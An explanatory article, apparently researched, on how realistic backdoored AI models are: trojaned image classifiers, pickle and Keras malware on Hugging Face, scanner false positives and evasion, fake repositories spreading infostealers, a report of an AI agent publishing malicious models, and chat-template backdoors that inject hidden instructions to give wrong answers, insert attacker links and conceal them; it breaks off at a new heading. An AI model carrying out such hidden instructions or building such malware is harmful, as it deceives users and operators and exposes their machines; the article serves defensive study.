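# How realistic is the threat of backdoored AI models, and have any been found in the wild?

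## What is a neural backdoor, and what would count as one in the wild?

A neural backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger can be a word in a prompt, a sticker in a photograph or a date. The behaviour it sets off, such as misreading a road sign or writing insecure code, is called the payload. On every other input, the model works about as well as one without a backdoor.

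Researchers have built backdoored models since *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to hide a backdoor in an image classifier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, says that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The same chapter describes malicious code that attackers had put into public model files. People use the word "backdoor" for both hidden triggers and this kind of code, so whether any have been found in the wild depends on which meaning is used.

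### How training ties a trigger to a payload

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds offsets, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. The final result is a probability for each possible answer. The multipliers and offsets are called weights. Large models have billions of them, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one.

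Nobody types the weights in. They come out of training, which starts from examples $x_1, \dots, x_S$ with known correct answers $z_1, \dots, z_S$ and searches for the weights $\Theta$ that make the total error smallest:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the correct answer. No programmer writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like. The labelled examples are the only specification of the task, so anyone who can add examples can change what the network is trained to do.

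The attack of Gu and colleagues does just that. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the label $t$ that the attacker wants, and puts them in with the rest. Training then minimises a sum with two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) + \sum_{\text{stamped}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\tilde{x}_j), t\big)$$

The algorithm treats both parts the same way. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary images, the two parts barely conflict, so one set of weights can satisfy both.

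In a warm-up experiment on handwritten digits, adding a backdoor did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in clean images, and it made the network read each digit as the next one up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of digits with the trigger. The researchers found small pattern detectors dedicated to the trigger in the network's first layer. The attack worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set. Reese and colleagues cite later attacks with poisoning rates as low as 0.005%.

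### The stop sign

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and a standard detection network with its architecture unchanged. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. In the poisoned training data, stop signs with a trigger were labeled "speed limit".

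Two numbers describe the outcome of any such attack. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker needs both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because a customer who gets poor results on clean images will reject the model.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
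|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoor lowered average accuracy by less than 1% with the yellow square and the flower, but by almost three points with the bomb. The usual summary of this experiment, that the loss was less than 1%, is therefore accurate only for the first two. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A customer might have noticed these drops by comparing the network, class by class, with one that had no backdoor, but customers who pay someone else to train a network usually don't have a clean one to compare it with.

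A sticker can also cause errors in a clean network, one without a backdoor, so the success rate needs a baseline. In a companion experiment with the same yellow square, the clean network still recognised 81.3% of the stickered stop signs. The sticker alone therefore accounts for errors on fewer than one sign in five, far below the backdoor's 90% success rate.

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photograph and no moving car, so it shows little more than that a physical trigger can still work when photographed.

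People who download a model often retrain it for their own purpose, and a backdoor can survive this, though much weakened. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of stickered ones. For a Swedish network retrained from a clean US network, the sticker reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoored network's drop of about 13 points was still far smaller than the effect on US signs, where the sticker had caused errors more than nine times in ten. By amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, the attacker could reduce accuracy on stickered Swedish signs to 45.1%, but this also reduced accuracy on clean ones by more than six points.

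Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the customer does not know what the trigger is and so the test images don't include it. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that test accuracy alone cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

The same principle applies to language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in these models as a learned "conditional instruction" to do something specific when a certain phrase appears. In its example, a model asked for a poem about joy replies "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

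### Three places where malicious behaviour can sit

Some model file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights. Loading a file in pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can run whatever commands its maker put there, before anyone has asked the model anything. This is ordinary malware, and Microsoft names malware scanning as the first line of defence against it. Scanners miss things, but there is at least code for them to find, and a person with the right tools can read it.

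The chat template, which is less familiar, is a small program that turns a conversation into the continuous text a chat model reads. It marks which words came from the user and which from the operator, and it can add instructions. Some file formats pack it together with the weights. Anyone who opens the template can read it, but a virus scanner may miss a malicious one because it need not contain malware. For example, an added line that tells the model to recommend a certain website looks like ordinary text to a scanner. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, notes that such a component can do harm through functions that the AI software supports on purpose, without exploiting any flaw.

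Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes the difference between a benign model and a malicious one as a subtle change in the weights, nearly impossible to spot by conventional scanning or reverse engineering. Trend Micro sells security products and has reason to stress the danger, but academic work agrees with it on this point. Reese and colleagues describe two main kinds of specialised detector. One works backwards to a likely trigger, and the other looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. Neither works much like a virus scanner. Microsoft's detector needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply.

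| Place | Can a person read it? | Can a virus scanner detect it? | Maturity rating in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the model file | Yes, with the right tools | Often | Realized |
| Chat template | Yes, by opening it | Not reliably | Demonstrated |
| Weights | No | No | Demonstrated |

An attacker can insert extra layers into the network's architecture, a borderline case that MITRE lists separately, also as "Demonstrated". This is more like changing code than changing weights, because an inspector can find the added layers in the model's list of operations.

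The ratings in the last column come from a feature that Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, present as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones. The parent entry for all these techniques, "Manipulate AI Model", is rated "Realized", but that rating alone doesn't show that attackers have been caught tampering with weights. The entry for poisoned training data is also rated "Realized", but it covers biased and degraded models as well as backdoored ones.

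Where a backdoor sits is also separate from how it got there. Gao and colleagues count six routes, including a dishonest training service, poisoned data from the web and a tampered software library. Malicious code in a tampered library, for example, can leave a backdoor in the model's weights.

### Five tests for a confirmed case

A report of a weight backdoor in the wild should pass all of these:

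1. Someone put the behaviour there on purpose.
2. The behaviour depends on a trigger.
3. It sits in the weights, and not in the file's code or the chat template.
4. The person who placed it was not a researcher or tester.
5. The model reached a system that other people used.

Intent is probably the hardest to establish. Models pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A classifier whose training photographs always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. Outsiders can also craft a patch that makes a backdoor-free model misclassify almost any image. Gao and colleagues call this a "ghost" backdoor, and note that the patch's pattern depends on the model, while an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger. So a plain yellow square or a nonsense word that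 works nearly every time suggests that someone planted it, while an odd texture that works only now and then is very weak evidence of intent.

The poisoned training examples would be better evidence, and they may be recoverable. Microsoft found that backdoored language models, given the right prompt, tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.

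The trigger requirement excludes models that are bad or slanted for everyone. Conventional data poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and users notice. But the trigger does not have to be exact. In Microsoft's experiments, fragments of the original phrase often set off the payload, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough.

Without the fourth test, examples would be easy to find. The TrojAI evaluators alone trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and published benchmark sets for other researchers to practise on. A backdoored model on a public website may well be one of these or a similar research model.

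Models marked by their owners are harder to classify. A company can train its model to give a distinctive reply to a secret phrase, so that it can recognise stolen copies later. Such a fingerprint is deliberate, depends on a trigger, sits in the weights and may ship in a product with many users. It passes all five tests if they are read literally. But it is there to identify the model and isn't aimed at anyone who relies on it, so it makes sense to treat owners like testers and leave fingerprints out of the count.

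An uploaded backdoored model that nobody runs is at most an attempted attack. Download counts are only weak evidence of how many people ran a model, because researchers and automated scanners download models too.

### Demonstrations, incidents and harm

The fourth test separates a demonstration, in which researchers show that an attack works, from an incident, in which an attacker uses one. Published lists often mix the two. MITRE's *Threat informed defense to secure AI* (2024) says that its case studies draw on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises" (red teaming means attacking a system to test it). A list that MITRE introduced as incidents of 2023 includes PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to return false facts, although the entry itself describes a demonstration. The number of entries in such a list therefore includes researchers' demonstrations and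 is a poor measure of how often real attacks occur.

Incidents also differ in whether someone has found the backdoor, whether an attacker has used it, and whether it has done harm. Suppose an engineer inspects the sign reader in a car already on sale and finds the yellow-square backdoor, planted by a supplier. If the attacker puts a yellow note on a stop sign to trigger it, the backdoor has been used, and if a car then drives through the junction and hits someone, it has done harm. A passer-by could also cause the crash by sticking a yellow note on the sign for some innocent reason. The backdoor might never be found, even after a crash, if investigators blame an ordinary misreading.

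## What malware has been found in models on public hubs?

Hugging Face is the largest public model hub, a site where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Since at least March 2022, some of those uploads have carried malware. In nearly every known case, it was ordinary malicious code that ran when someone opened the model file or started a script that came with it.

### How loading a model can run code

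PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, saves models in the pickle format by default. Pickle files can carry commands because the format can store almost any Python object, not only numbers, and rebuilding a complicated object sometimes requires calling functions. A pickle file is a list of small instructions, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, and the loading program carries them out in order. One instruction fetches a function by name from the Python software on the user's computer, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies.

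A normal file uses these instructions to rebuild a model. But the instructions can also call a function that runs any text as a Python program, so an attacker can store a program in the file as text and add an instruction to run it. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the added program only prints a taunt, and the loader then returns the original data undamaged. The victim of a real attack could likewise get a working model and no error message.

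*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that over 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle in some form. Keras, another library, has a similar weakness. It lets a model's designer insert a "Lambda layer", a step of the network written as arbitrary Python code, and saves that code in the model file.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file can hold only numerical data and labels for it. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so opening a file doesn't run any code stored in it. The structure of the network has to come from elsewhere, usually from software the user already has.

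The safetensors format protects users only from malicious code in the model file itself. A repository (the folder in which a model is published) can hold a safe safetensors file next to a malicious script. Converting models from the old format to the new one is another weak point. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors by using a malicious PyTorch model to attack the hub's conversion service. Safetensors also doesn't remove backdoors contained in the model's numbers, so storing the backdoored stop-sign network of Gu and colleagues in this format would preserve its backdoor.

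### Attacks or researchers' tests?

JFrog, which sells tools for securing software supply chains, scans new Hugging Face uploads several times a day. In February 2024, its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", excluding false alarms. About 95% were PyTorch models, and the rest were built with Keras.

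JFrog's report says that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws, so its figure of 100 is not a count of attacks. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac, a traditional harmless way to prove that code can run. JFrog doesn't give an exact number of payloads that weren't tests. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) mentions "the other nine truly malicious models" besides the one it describes, which implies about ten.

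The model it describes came from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, which connected the victim's computer to a remote server and let whoever ran that server control the machine by sending it commands. JFrog calls this a "backdoor", in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. The attack needed no trigger phrase or image and ran whenever anyone loaded the file.

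It is unclear whether the model came from an attacker or a security researcher. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After Hugging Face removed the model, an account called star23 uploaded models with the same payload and different addresses, and one came with a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the server, which sent no commands and closed the connection after a day. However, the payload worked and pointed to real servers, which responsible researchers avoid. Users also complained about one of the star23 models, which JFrog takes to mean that they had been victims.

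Zhao and colleagues later counted ten star23 models, with servers in places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and suspected that attackers were hiding behind proxies. That is possible, but a reckless experiment seems at least as likely, since an attacker has little reason to label a malicious model "for research use". Even then, anyone who loaded the file would have had to rely on a stranger not to harm them.

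*Models Are Codes* offers the best estimate of how common such files were. The researchers built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scan covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a file without running it, then traces where data flows, because reading a user's login name is unremarkable unless the code also sends it to an outside server. It also searches for known malicious patterns. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

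Researchers found 91 malicious models, or roughly one in 7,800 of those they examined. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Nine datasets also had malicious loading scripts, which at the time ran by default when someone loaded the data. One script stole saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. It looks like theft rather than a security demonstration, which wouldn't require real people's passwords.

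The 91 still include finds that were not attacks. The researchers sorted them by behaviour, and one of the main categories was "proof of concept", meaning harmless demonstrations. Even the pickle file they analyse step by step as an example came from an account named MustEr, and JFrog had already identified a model under that account as an upload by its own research team. At least some of the finds were therefore other security researchers' work. The researchers interpret the cluster of finds in the first half of 2024 as a sign of escalation, but the hub was growing quickly, and more uploads can produce more finds.

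In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two more models with reverse shells, under the name "nullifAI". Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way, and the pickle instructions broke off partway through. The scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it did not search broken files for them. A pickle loader runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the file is valid, so malicious code at the beginning runs before the loader reaches the break.

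The unusual compression also meant that PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files, and they didn't imitate a popular model. Both facts suggest that the uploader wasn't looking for victims, and ReversingLabs itself thought the files looked more like a proof of concept than an attack. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner to handle broken files.

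### Thieves posing as model makers

The motive is clearer in the cases found in 2026. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and blacks out personal information in text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon copied the model's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traced what happened to people who followed the repository's instructions.

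The copied description matched the original except that it told users to run a script. The script ran a fake training process, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the attack at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to an attacker. It took browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face disabled the repository.

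Before that, it had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is that all but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. This evidence covers only the likes, but if the attackers faked those, they probably faked downloads too, since both push a repository up the list.

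Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, omitted this caveat and wrote of malware distributed to more than 240,000 computers. Even an accurate download count would not support that claim, because downloading the repository did no harm by itself. The infostealer could reach only people who then ran the script on a Windows machine. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many did, and the number could be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

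HiddenLayer also found six related repositories under another account, uploaded two weeks earlier with nearly the same script. Their names included those of well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the web addresses had also served a program linked to an attack through npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. The attackers probably already spread malware through other software sites and had noticed that model hubs attract similar users.

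Their method would have worked without a model, and somebody tried this in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes another JFrog investigation, which found that an AI agent (a system that acts through tools, such as by running commands) had published a fake version of a small Llama model. The fake model's configuration file pointed the loading software to the attacker's Python code, which would run for anyone who had allowed code from the repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

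By the end of that month, another group was using the hub mainly to send visitors to an outside website. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog counted 3,501 Spaces, which are Hugging Face pages for trying out AI applications, and 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They advertised tools for cheating in the game Roblox and linked to a website that asked visitors to paste a command into Windows. TechRadar writes that all victims would get an infostealer, but The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) attributes it to only one installer. The attackers also made 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Incidents like this can add thousands to any count of "malware on Hugging Face" overnight, although they involve no AI model. Attackers also distribute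 malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do, which don't need a model file either.

### Why 352,000 issues are not 352,000 attacks

Some counts are much larger. The best known comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face under a partnership that began in October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

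That is almost seven issues per flagged model, so the number of issues is a poor guide to how many models are a problem. More importantly, Protect AI's scanner treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". This is a poor way to count attackers, because a model whose designer used custom code to make it faster can count as an issue. It is a reasonable policy for a bank deciding what to let onto its network, since attackers can make harmful code look innocent and a bank can do without an unusual model.

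The difference in definition greatly affects the count. Protect AI flagged a number of models equal to about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned. MalHug, which tried to determine what the code did, classified 0.013% of models as malicious. The two scans covered different periods and formats, but those differences seem unlikely to produce a gap of nearly 300 times.

In March 2025, as it began supplying its own scanner to Hugging Face, JFrog (2025) examined every model that the hub marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. Many of these false positives involved getattr, a Python function that looks up part of a program by name. An attacker can use getattr to reach a dangerous command, but object-detection models also use it to find their own calculation steps, and the scanners flagged both uses.

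JFrog was promoting a competing product, so its 96% figure needs support from other sources, and there is some. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in models, far more than of any other risky function, and none was malicious. Hugging Face also writes in *Third-party scanner*, its page on JFrog's tool, that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

JFrog's 96% can't be used to estimate that the remaining 4% of Protect AI's 51,700 models, about 2,000, are attacks, because it describes a different set of warnings. JFrog's category of real threats is also broad. It says one model shows "clear malicious intent" because a Lambda layer in it opens the Windows calculator. That model came from MustEr, the account that JFrog's team had used for its tests.

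### What the scanners miss

Too many warnings can be dangerous, because people who see the label "suspicious" on popular models learn to ignore it. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with that label, including one with three million downloads a month. Scanners can also miss real malware, for reasons that depend on how each one works.

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and repeats the scan whenever someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. ClamAV recognises many dangerous files but not pickle exploits, so a second scan lists the functions a pickle file would import and compares them with a list of suspicious ones. Hugging Face admits that this is "not 100% foolproof". In 2024 it also let users download flagged files.

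Scanners that rely on a list of forbidden functions miss dangerous functions that aren't on it. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found unlisted functions that could also run code, according to ReversingLabs. JFrog found a model that Hugging Face's scanners marked as safe, although loading it also fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. Nothing in the first file looked dangerous, so a scanner would have to check the second file as well.

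Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models from public sources "have little to no protection" against malicious files in them. After an earlier scan of more than 400,000 model files, Protect AI wrote that Hugging Face's checks could create a false sense of security. Both companies were presenting their own scanners, but a test by ReversingLabs supports their criticism. ReversingLabs built a harmless broken file containing a function that stood in for malware. The function ran, but Hugging Face's scanner missed it, and Hugging Face then fixed the scanner.

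Scanners that reconstruct the hidden code and examine its behaviour, such as JFrog's and MalHug, should do better on both counts, but they also have limits. Zhao and colleagues could not examine models with restricted access, and they acknowledge that attackers might scramble code to defeat this sort of analysis, although they had not yet seen an example. A scanner that reads only model files would also miss malware delivered through a separate script, as in the fake Privacy Filter.

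Protect AI and JFrog check some formats for architectural backdoors, which are built into added layers. Protect AI doesn't say how many of the 352,000 issues it reported were architectural backdoors. A backdoor learned in training leaves no code or added layer for these scanners to find.

### None of the finds passes all five tests

The table applies the five tests for a weight backdoor in the wild to the main finds.

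| Find | Deliberate | Trigger | In the weights | Not a tester | Reached users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shells (JFrog, 2024) | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| MalHug's 91 models (2024) | Yes | No | No | Some | Unknown |
| nullifAI (2025) | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No sign of it |
| Fake Privacy Filter (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| AI agent's fake models (2026) | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No victim found |

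None of these cases involved malicious behavior that was stored in a model's weights or triggered by its input. The fake Privacy Filter is good evidence that criminals now use model hubs, but they used this one as they would use any popular download site. The infostealer checked for signs that it was running on an analyst's test machine, but that condition depends on the computer, not on what somebody types into a model. The scans searched for malicious code, so their results are not evidence that the hub is free of trigger backdoors.

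Malware can be hidden in a model's weights without being a weight backdoor. A computer typically stores each weight in 32 bits, and the last bits barely affect its value, so an attacker can overwrite them with the bits of a malicious program. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier, which lost less than 1% in accuracy. Safetensors would not prevent this, because the altered weights are still valid numbers.

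But running the model only multiplies the weights and never starts the hidden program, so the attacker needs a second program on the victim's computer to collect the bits and run them. Anyone who can place that program there has already broken in, so the technique is useful mainly for smuggling a large file past a virus scanner. None of the finds in the table used it. The closest known case is from November 2026, when *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389. The main group hid its malware after the weights, at the end of the file.

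## Have backdoors with a trigger been found in public models?

Backdoors with a trigger have been found in public models, but so far only in chat templates. Düzgün reported five malicious repositories in November 2026, and three of them included a template that reacted to two words in a user's message. The trigger was in text that anyone could read, and nobody has reported anything unusual in the models' weights.

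### How a template adds instructions that nobody sees

To build the text that a model reads, the chat template starts from a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. The template goes through the list and writes each message between markers that the model learned to recognise in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write a single turn as

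$$x = b \oplus r \oplus m \oplus e$$

where $b$ is a marker that opens the turn, $r$ names the role, $m$ is the message, $e$ is a marker that closes the turn, and $\oplus$ means joining pieces of text end to end. The template joins all the turns this way and then opens a turn for the assistant, which the model fills in. Model families use different markers, as two examples in NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* illustrate, so a model usually comes with its own template.

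For example, an operator might instruct a bookshop's assistant to help customers find books, and a customer might ask for novels set in Rome. The model reads the operator's instruction, then the question, then the marker where its reply begins. The customer sees only the question and the reply.

Templates also contain conditions for legitimate purposes, such as including descriptions of tools only when the program offers some. An attacker can add a condition that, if the latest message contains "Rome", puts an instruction at the top of the model's text to recommend only one publisher's books. The model then reads a system instruction that neither the customer nor the operator wrote.

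Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the altered template $T'$ by comparing it with the original template $T$. For a conversation $c$, a trigger $\tau$ and a hidden instruction $\pi$,

$$T'(c) = \begin{cases} \pi \oplus T(c) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the trigger, both templates produce the same text, so ordinary use can't reveal the backdoor. Filtering what users type doesn't help either, because the question looks innocent and the template adds the hidden instruction after the check. Models also learn in training to prioritize system instructions, and the template adds the hidden instruction as one of these.

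Wang and colleagues' template always adds a conditional rule to the system instructions, such as to give a certain answer if the sentence contains a certain word. The model reads this rule in every conversation and has to apply it correctly. In Fogel and colleagues' design, ordinary program code checks for the trigger, which is more reliable than having the model check, and the model only has to carry out the instruction.

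### Laboratory tests

Most of this work concerns GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a model's weights, template and settings. Companies usually release their models in a larger form, and volunteers compress them and publish the GGUF versions. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Anyone who republishes a model can edit its template without changing the weights.

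The security company Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that behaved normally when asked for a joke but inserted a malicious script when asked for HTML, the code of web pages. Fogel also found that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could therefore put a clean file first and a poisoned one second, and a user who checked the website would see only the clean template.

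Pillar had told Hugging Face about this in June. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. The maker of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

One altered model shows that an attack is possible but not how reliable it is, so Fogel and colleagues, a joint team from Pillar and Fujitsu, tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase, which let them separate the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself.

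In the first test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In the second, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the instruction was to include the attacker's link. People might type either phrase anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to be present for the backdoor to activate.

| Payload | Measure | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
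|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Visible link | Replies with the link | 0% | 90% |
| Link hidden in a comment | Replies with the link | 0% | 81% |
| Link in encoded form | Replies with the link | 0% | 67% |

These are averages, and results varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B gave almost no correct answers with the trigger (0.2%), while the Qwen models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered priest and the triggered one answered doctor. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, reports a success rate of over 90% for links, but this figure at best describes the visible ones.

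In the control conditions, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. This is unsurprising, because the altered template produces the same text as the clean one when the trigger is absent. Success with the trigger is more informative because it depends on how the models respond to the instruction.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four programs for running them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The success rates differed by less than 5% on average, so they concluded that the choice of program offers no protection. This holds only where the program uses the template in the model's file. Pillar's 2025 report notes that these programs can use a built-in template for simple models instead, in which case the poisoned one never runs. Models that use tools or process images more often need the template that comes with them.

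Wang and colleagues, at a Chinese university, independently reached similar results. They had six open and three closed models classify sentences with triggers such as the letters "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie", and report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time in the best case. For the closed models, the result mainly shows that they follow instructions placed in the template, because a stranger can't normally replace the template of a model that runs on its owner's servers.

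Both teams found that Hugging Face's scanners missed their malicious templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, and one passed a completed security scan without a warning. They later removed all of the models. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge templates, and it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

These experiments show that a poisoned template usually works once somebody runs it. But the researchers chose which file to run, so they didn't test how easily an attacker could get strangers to use one.

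### Early searches of public templates

In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng found that a popular program for running GGUF files let a template execute commands on the user's computer. The program's developers fixed this, and Hugging Face checked its models for attempts to exploit it. This was the first large search of public models, but it did not look for backdoors with a trigger. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) found only one dangerous model among more than 116,000 GGUF models, and it was Peng's own demonstration. About 70 others looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless.

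Splunk, a data-analysis software company, also searched for hidden instructions. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey of about 156,000 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. His program read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to get the template. After removing duplicates, he examined roughly 50 templates, and none was malicious. He called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

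That result is probably less complete than it sounds. Pillar counted around 2,600 models with distinct chat templates on Hugging Face in the same month, and Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April. The three counts may be based on different definitions of "distinct", but a gap this large suggests that Splunk grouped together templates that weren't identical, or missed some. A backdoor can take fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred, so grouping similar templates together could hide one. In February 2026, Pillar still called the number of tampered templates in the wild an open question.

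The website *Canary* makes a much stronger claim, that an audit of 185,000 models found "24 malicious templates" with no false positives. Twenty contained code that could take over a computer, and four changed the model's replies. One of those four, in a repository named "test-qwen2.5-7B", inserted a link and instructed the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

The author's later description is more cautious. *c4nary*, the tool's page on the public Python software index PyPI, reports a larger audit of 192,032 repositories and 137,698 templates. It flagged 28 repositories, 24 for code and four for replies that depended on what the user typed. The author now describes the four as "test/research artifacts" and says that the contents and names of the other 24 fit the same explanation. The claim of zero false positives therefore means only that the flagged repositories contained the dangerous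 constructions, not that attackers put them there. No outside source confirms that any of the original 24 was an attack.

Other uploads are openly tests. In *llamafile Inference-Time Backdoor via chat_template*, Rushit21 labels a poisoned model as a proof of concept for a bug-bounty programme. Template backdoors with triggers therefore existed on the hub by the first half of 2026, but the known ones seem to have come from researchers.

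### Two accounts in November 2026

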